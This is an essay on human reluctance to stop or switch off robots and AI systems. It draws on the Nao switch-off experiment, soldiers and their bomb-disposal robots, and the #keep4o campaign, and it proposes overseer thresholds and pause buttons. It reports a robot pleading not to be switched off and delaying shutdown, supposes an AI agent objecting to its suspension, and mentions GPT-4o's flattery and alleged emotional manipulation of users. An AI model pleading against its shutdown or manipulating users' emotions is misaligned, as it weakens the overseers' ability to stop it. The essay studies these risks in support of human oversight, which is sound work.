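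Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, tested a robot's plea to stay on separately from its social skills. Eighty-five people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The Nao joked and talked about itself with some people and kept to the task with others. A voice from a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. With about half of them, the Nao begged them not to and said it was scared.

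Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 left the Nao robot on, compared with 1 of the other 42. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the sample is small, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 13 to 42 percentage points. Whether the robot had been chatty made no reliable difference to this choice.

People took longest to switch off the task-focused robot when it objected. They took 14.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.2 seconds for the chatty robot when it objected and 4 to 5 seconds when there was no objection. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that an emotional plea clashed with the impression the task-focused robot had made, so part of the delay may have been surprise. These averages leave out everyone who never tried to switch the robot off, probably including the most reluctant people.

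Some of the people who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it or that it didn't want to be switched off. Others said they had a free choice, were curious about what it would do next, or were afraid of doing something wrong.

Nobody refused in the first experiment, perhaps because participants were given an instruction rather than an option. Horstmann and colleagues also describe a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments with a robot as the victim. Every participant followed instructions to give it the highest shock, 450 volts, though many were uncomfortable. In the comparable experiment with a human victim, 40% gave the highest shock. An operator whose job includes stopping a system is more like the people who were given instructions than those who were given an option. A firm could therefore probably reduce hesitation by deciding in advance who must stop a system and when.

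*It was Tragic* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Őrsi and colleagues in which people who viewed robots favourably were more likely to grant a robot's request to stay on. In Horstmann and colleagues' experiment, the robot's objection to being switched off delayed people with milder views of robots but made no reliable difference to those with very negative views. A firm might naturally put enthusiasts in charge of its AI, but they could be the slowest to stop it.

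In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), people talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and rated how its reply made them feel. A reply meant to prolong the conversation resembles the Nao robot's objection to being switched off, but the comparison is looser because closing a chat doesn't shut down the system.

An AI agent might object to being suspended because of its work, for example because accounts are due in an hour. That objection could be correct, which would make it harder to dismiss than a robot's fear of the dark. An experiment on agents should therefore include cases where the agent is right to object and cases where it is wrong.

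### What reluctance could cost

Leaving the robot on did no harm in either switch-off experiment. In real oversight, the reason for stopping a system is usually that it may be doing damage. Suppose an overseer stops a system when:

q × H > V + d

Here q is the overseer's estimate of the chance that the system has gone wrong, and H is the harm it would do if left running. V is the value of the work lost by stopping it, and d is how much the overseer dislikes stopping it, expressed in money.

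If H is $1,000 and V is $100, an overseer with no feelings about the system stops it once q is above 10%. An overseer whose reluctance to stop it is worth $50 waits until q is above 15%. But if H is $100,000, the thresholds are 0.1% and 0.15%, so almost any sign of trouble is enough for both overseers to stop the system.

Trust in a teammate could be more dangerous than reluctance to switch it off (d), because trust affects the overseer's estimate of the chance of a loss (q). Suppose a warning light means a 5% chance of losing $100,000. An overseer who is sure the system won't fail might put the chance at 0.05%, expect a loss of $50 instead of $5,000, and let it run. We can learn something about d from the switch-off experiments but almost nothing about q, since nobody in them had to judge whether the robot was faulty.

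The harm a delay causes depends on what the system is doing. Ten extra seconds don't matter if an AI is drafting next month's budget, but an agent sending three wrong payments a second would send another 30.

### Soldiers and their bomb-disposal robots

Bomb-disposal soldiers use robots to take risks in place of people. If soldiers became too attached to a robot to send it towards a bomb, they might go themselves. For her doctoral research, *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel about the robots they used every day.

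Soldiers often gave their robots names and genders and showed a kind of empathy towards them, according to PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013). When a robot was destroyed, they felt frustrated, angry and even sad. University of Washington's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield* reports that they told Carpenter this attachment didn't affect their performance. Carpenter still wondered whether it could compromise battlefield outcomes.

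The soldiers' answer deserves some weight, because they knew the work and had seen what happened when a robot was lost. But a soldier might not notice waiting an extra minute before sending in a favourite robot, or might not admit to it in an interview. Carpenter's interviews are good evidence that attachment exists, but establishing how often it changed a decision would require a record of the decisions.

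Anger at losing a robot may also be practical, since the next bomb could be more dangerous without it. Some operators said the robot felt like an extension of themselves, so they may be protecting it as part of their own body rather than as a teammate.

Mission records could help test Carpenter's worry. If units assigned identical robots to teams at random each day, researchers could compare days when a team had its usual robot with days when it had another, looking at how soon the team sent the robot forward and how close people went to the bomb. Comparing named robots with unnamed ones wouldn't work, since soldiers may be more likely to name the robots that have survived longest.

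### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in May 2024, was the default in ChatGPT for over a year. When OpenAI withdrew it, users organised under the hashtag #keep4o.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, then restores it for paying users within days |
| 27 September 2025 | OpenAI confirms that ChatGPT may switch models during sensitive conversations, whichever model the user chose |
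| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces that it will retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires it from ChatGPT but keeps versions available to developers |
| 28 February 2026 | More than thirty people hold a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters |
| July 2026 | A coalition asks OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or at least promise not to delete them |

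OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's conversational style and warmth. It said it could now retire the model because newer ones had improved in style and warmth and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. A petition for the model's weights objected that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all.

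The longest-running petition, which asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available, had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026, according to the Chinese news article *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026). The article also reports that OpenAI has not responded to the later requests.

Users wanted GPT-4o back for several reasons. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user wrote that a companion called Rui wasn't Rui without GPT-4o, so keeping the same app and chat history would not have been enough for that user.

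Some of the anger was about having no say. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (28% against 15%), but not significantly more likely to use the language of grief. Someone can object to losing a model for the same reason they would object to losing a keyboard layout. In November 2026, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) made a similar case for keeping an interface, citing practical, professional and accessibility uses.

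*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers a longer period, with 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. The table shows what users asked for in the 27,560 posts that contained a clear demand. A post could contain more than one demand.

| Demand | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| That OpenAI explain or answer for its decisions | 46% |
| Access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| An end to changes in how the model behaved | 21% |
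| More control over which model they used | 20% |
| Respect for the rights or welfare of people or AI | 12% |
| Long-term preservation or independent use | 4% |
| Compensation or other redress | 1% |

These figures are approximate. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort the posts. So far, Wu has checked only how it sorted users' reasons, on a sample of 200.

Users also complained that the newer models were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested whether the models had lost empathy and reports that they had not. It also cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which would make their attachment a safety problem.

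GPT-4o had raised safety concerns. OpenAI had reversed an April 2025 update that made it too flattering, and families began suing the company in August 2025. In seven lawsuits that November, plaintiffs alleged that the model manipulated users' emotions. But OpenAI cited better replacements and low use when it announced the model's retirement, so the campaign doesn't show how users would have reacted to an emergency shutdown.

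The campaigners were customers rather than overseers, and people who didn't mind the change had no reason to post. The posts in Lai's study came from 381 accounts and those in Wu's from 6,270, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. The campaign does show that users' objections can delay a withdrawal, since GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for six more months. A company that wanted to withdraw a popular model for safety reasons could face the same pressure.

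### Punishing an AI that won't notice

People can also want to act against an AI for reasons that have little to do with making it safer. In an EASP conference abstract, de Mello and Inzlicht (2026) report three experiments on why people punish AI. When participants thought about AI wrongdoing in the abstract, they first wanted to penalise its creators. But when they had interacted with an AI that committed a moral violation, they chose to take tokens from it in a trust game. They preferred this to options meant to reform or deter it, even though they knew it wouldn't be aware of the punishment.

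De Mello and Inzlicht conclude that people wanted retribution. The abstract gives no sample or effect sizes, so it is hard to say how strong this desire was. The experiments also involved a moral violation, and people might respond differently to an arithmetic error such as a wrong total.

Punishment can correct a person who notices it, dislikes it and remembers it. Taking tokens from a program doesn't change its next answer unless someone uses the loss to retrain it. If ALEX-3 pays a supplier twice, a bad performance review won't prevent a third payment. To correct the error, the firm would have to find out why ALEX-3 missed the duplicate, fix the fault and test the system on old invoices. Suspending ALEX-3 could be part of punishing or correcting it. Suspension protects the firm while it lasts, but the same error can recur afterwards if nobody fixes the fault.

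A manager who feels that justice has been done may be less inclined to look for the fault, though de Mello and Inzlicht didn't test this. Eng and Yam, in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, found that people get less sense of justice from punishing a machine than from punishing a person. This might reduce that risk, or it might lead people to look for a human to blame. A firm would do well to write its procedure for AI errors before one occurs and people are angry.

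### Four reasons to spare a machine

Reluctance to stop a machine can come from attachment, sympathy, moral concern or ingroup loyalty. These can occur together, but they predict different behaviour.

| Explanation | What the person wants to protect | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment | A particular machine they have a history with | They hesitate to stop a familiar machine but not an identical new one |
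| Sympathy | A machine that seems distressed | They hesitate when it pleads but not when it is silent |
| Moral concern | Any machine they think it is possible to wrong | They hesitate even if it is unfamiliar, silent and on nobody's team |
| Ingroup loyalty | A machine on their own side | They hesitate to stop their team's machine but not an equally familiar and likeable one from another team |

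Sympathy has the clearest experimental support, since the Nao's objection changed what people did after only ten minutes with the robot. The user who missed Rui illustrates attachment. The evidence for moral concern is less clear because Wu's category for rights and welfare combines claims about AI with claims about its users. Moral concern should be weakest among people who care less about AIs because they aren't biological.

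Ingroup loyalty is largely untested here. Students in Fraune's experiments spared robot teammates from loud noise, but neither switch-off experiment included a robot from another team. The soldiers and the GPT-4o users could have had any of the four motives, or they may just not have wanted to lose something useful.

A direct test would have participants oversee two equally reliable AI agents, one on their own team and one on a rival team, and pay them according to the final result. Both agents would sometimes malfunction, with the same warning signs. The experimenter would record how quickly participants stopped each agent and how often they stopped one that was working properly. Asking participants to estimate the chance of a fault would show whether loyalty made them reluctant to act or made the warning seem less serious.

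Varying whether stopping the agent was permanent would also help. Bartneck and colleagues told players that the iCat would lose its memory forever, but an operator can often suspend software and restart it unchanged. Retiring a model doesn't require deleting it either. In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released, for as long as the company exists. If people are mainly reluctant to destroy a system, a firm could give its operators a pause button that erases nothing and postpone any decision about deletion until after the emergency.
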